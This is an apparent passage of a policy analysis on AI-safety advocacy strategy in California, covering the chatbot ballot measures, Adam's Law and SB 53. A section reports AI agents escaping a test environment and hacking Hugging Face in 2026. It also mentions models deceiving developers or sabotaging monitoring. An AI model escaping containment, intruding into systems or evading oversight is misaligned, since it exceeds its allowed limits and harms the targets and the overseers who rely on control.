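Alastair Mactaggart's threat of a ballot measure worked in 2018 because he could afford a campaign and the companies had no measure of their own. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group led by James Steyer, tried something similar in 2025. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict chatbots for children, that October, and a week later the group filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

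CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI then proposed a rival measure that largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, so Common Sense could have won a majority and still lost to OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to earlier California ballot fights over new technology, including Proposition 22 in 2020. Ride-hailing companies paid for the campaign for that measure, which let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

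On 9 January 2026 Common Sense and OpenAI merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country, with age checks, parental controls and a ban on advertising aimed at children. Other advocates objected that Common Sense had negotiated alone. One told LAist that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Mactaggart's second measure limited amendments to keep legislators from weakening it, but a similar limit in this case could have kept them from strengthening a measure that a company had helped write.

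Steyer left room for a deal, saying a bill from the legislature would spare everyone the cost of a campaign, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). In February, Fairplay (2026), a children's group, and Encode announced that OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure. In March, a coalition was still asking the company to withdraw it fully. EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition, said the measure limited families' ability to sue.

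The legislature passed its own bill at the end of August, and Newsom signed it in September. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose family says ChatGPT coached him before his suicide. It requires parental controls, age verification and crisis support, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against harmful outputs. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that negotiations with OpenAI were tense and that Anthropic does not have to comply because it bars users under 18.

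The threat probably helped bring OpenAI into negotiations, but so did Raine's death and the lawsuits against the company. The groups that refused to support the merged measure seem to have improved the outcome, since the legislature can strengthen Adam's Law by a simple majority. Their refusal resembles Brunner's rejection of a hybrid in 2014, though there is better evidence of what this compromise would have contained.

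Donors worried about catastrophe could easily pay to collect signatures for a ballot measure. The merged measure needed 546,651, and Mactaggart's 2018 campaign cost little more than $3 million. Yet a proposal for a California AI safety commission never reached the 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Companies can also now respond to a future measure by filing a competing one and spending far more than $3 million on it.

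### Asking agencies to act

In 2014 advocates could appeal to an agency with power over internet providers and a majority open to persuasion. No federal agency is in that position on AI. The FTC is trying to limit state laws, and *Loper Bright* makes it harder for any agency to apply an old statute to a new technology. The Trump administration has started work on one issue, AI risk, but nobody outside government controls what that work will produce. Hashim and Irwin report that its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026, commissioned a report on AI risks, and asked the senior defence official Emil Michael to set up ways of reporting incidents.

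States offer advocates more opportunities. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). But he leaves office in January 2027, and neither candidate to replace him would commit to two requirements he called for on the day he issued the order (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). Advocates who rely on the order could lose it faster than they lost the 2015 net neutrality rules.

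State attorneys general can act without any new rule. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. They followed the approach New Mexico had used against Meta. This strategy suits foundations because charities may spend without limit on research and complaints that help a prosecutor.

SB 53 creates similar work for outside researchers. Developers must publish their safety plans, follow them, and not mislead the public about them, so researchers can compare what a company promised with what it did. AI Forensics did similar work when it used X's advert archive to build a complaint under European law. California also lets members of the public report safety incidents, but officials don't have to review those reports.

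### Who was ready for the 2026 incidents

Scandals helped the privacy campaigns when someone had already drafted a law. Edward Snowden's disclosures arrived while the European Parliament was working on the GDPR, and the Cambridge Analytica story broke while Mactaggart was collecting signatures. Frances Haugen's documents led to hearings and new bills, but five years later there is still no federal law.

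The AI equivalent came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026), none of these incidents had to be reported under SB 53. The law mostly requires a report only after a model has caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The late amendments in 2025 had narrowed several of these categories to cases of actual harm.

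SB 1047 might have required a report of the break-in. The June 2024 version gave developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls around it, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A lawyer could dispute whether hacking one company met that condition. Still, the groups behind SB 1047 had proposed making developers report near misses two years before the public had a reason to care about them.

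OpenAI also moved quickly. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier, to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover a model that sabotaged only its own developer's monitoring, though OpenAI also proposed stronger internal security. Advocates who had wanted audits and a shutdown requirement now had to argue against a narrower proposal that OpenAI, the law's most prominent target, already supported.

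The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time for a new bill. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act already included incident reporting, the proposal most likely to benefit. It existed in several drafts, companies had begun to accept it, and the break-in showed what existing law missed.

Campaigners also depended on OpenAI to tell the public what had happened. Snowden and Haugen, by contrast, were insiders who took documents without permission. Snowden was a contractor, and the 2025 amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes how the amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed something alarming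 would have to rely on weaker general laws. Funders preparing for the next incident could pay for lawyers to advise such people.

### Where the comparison is weak

The net neutrality campaign had a simple demand only because the coalition chose one, and AI campaigners could do the same. The coalition settled on Title II, a term few people knew, over more complicated proposals from Mozilla, Tim Wu and others. A rule that companies must report when their AI breaks into someone else's computers would be at least as easy to explain. A critic could still reasonably say that the 2014 campaign has nothing to teach AI campaigners, because it had one regulator to persuade and they want many different things from many bodies. But laws passed in several places are harder to undo, since three commissioners can't repeal the laws of California, New York and the European Union in one vote. Working in several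 places at once also takes more money, which the AI donors can afford better than Ford's grantees could.

A second difference is that some AI developers ask for regulation. If companies want the rules, advocates may be unnecessary, or may be helping them shut out smaller competitors. Corporate support for regulation is not entirely new, since Google backed net neutrality and Amazon gave Virginia's privacy bill to its sponsor. Those cases suggest judging a company by the legal text it offers. Anthropic supported SB 53 after the September cuts, when the maximum fine was $1 million. The regulation OpenAI requested in August 2026 would burden the company more, since it would have covered OpenAI's own worst incident. Independent advocates are most useful when a company offers less than the public needs, as they were when OpenAI and Common Sense merged their ballot measures, but they can do this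 only if the company is not paying them.

The speed of AI development is the hardest difference to address. In June 2024, legislative staff described the models that SB 1047 would cover as "not yet known to exist". Two years later, AI agents were hacking companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and legislative staff acknowledged in their analysis that better training methods could make smaller models just as dangerous. SB 1047 would have let a state body change the threshold, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in an annual report to the legislature, starting in 2027.

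Laws that regulate conduct age better than laws that define a technology. Illinois's 2008 biometric law still worked against Facebook years later because it covered anyone who collected a face scan without consent. California's 2015 law on police searches already covers what people type into a chatbot. A duty to report any unauthorised intrusion by an AI system would apply however the developer had trained it. Regulating conduct works less well for harms that nobody can undo. Illinois residents could wait for the courts to apply their law, but a law that takes effect only after an engineered pandemic is too late to prevent it. Donors who expect very fast progress therefore have a reason to want rules that an agency can update quickly, even though agency rules have been the easiest for opponents to reverse.
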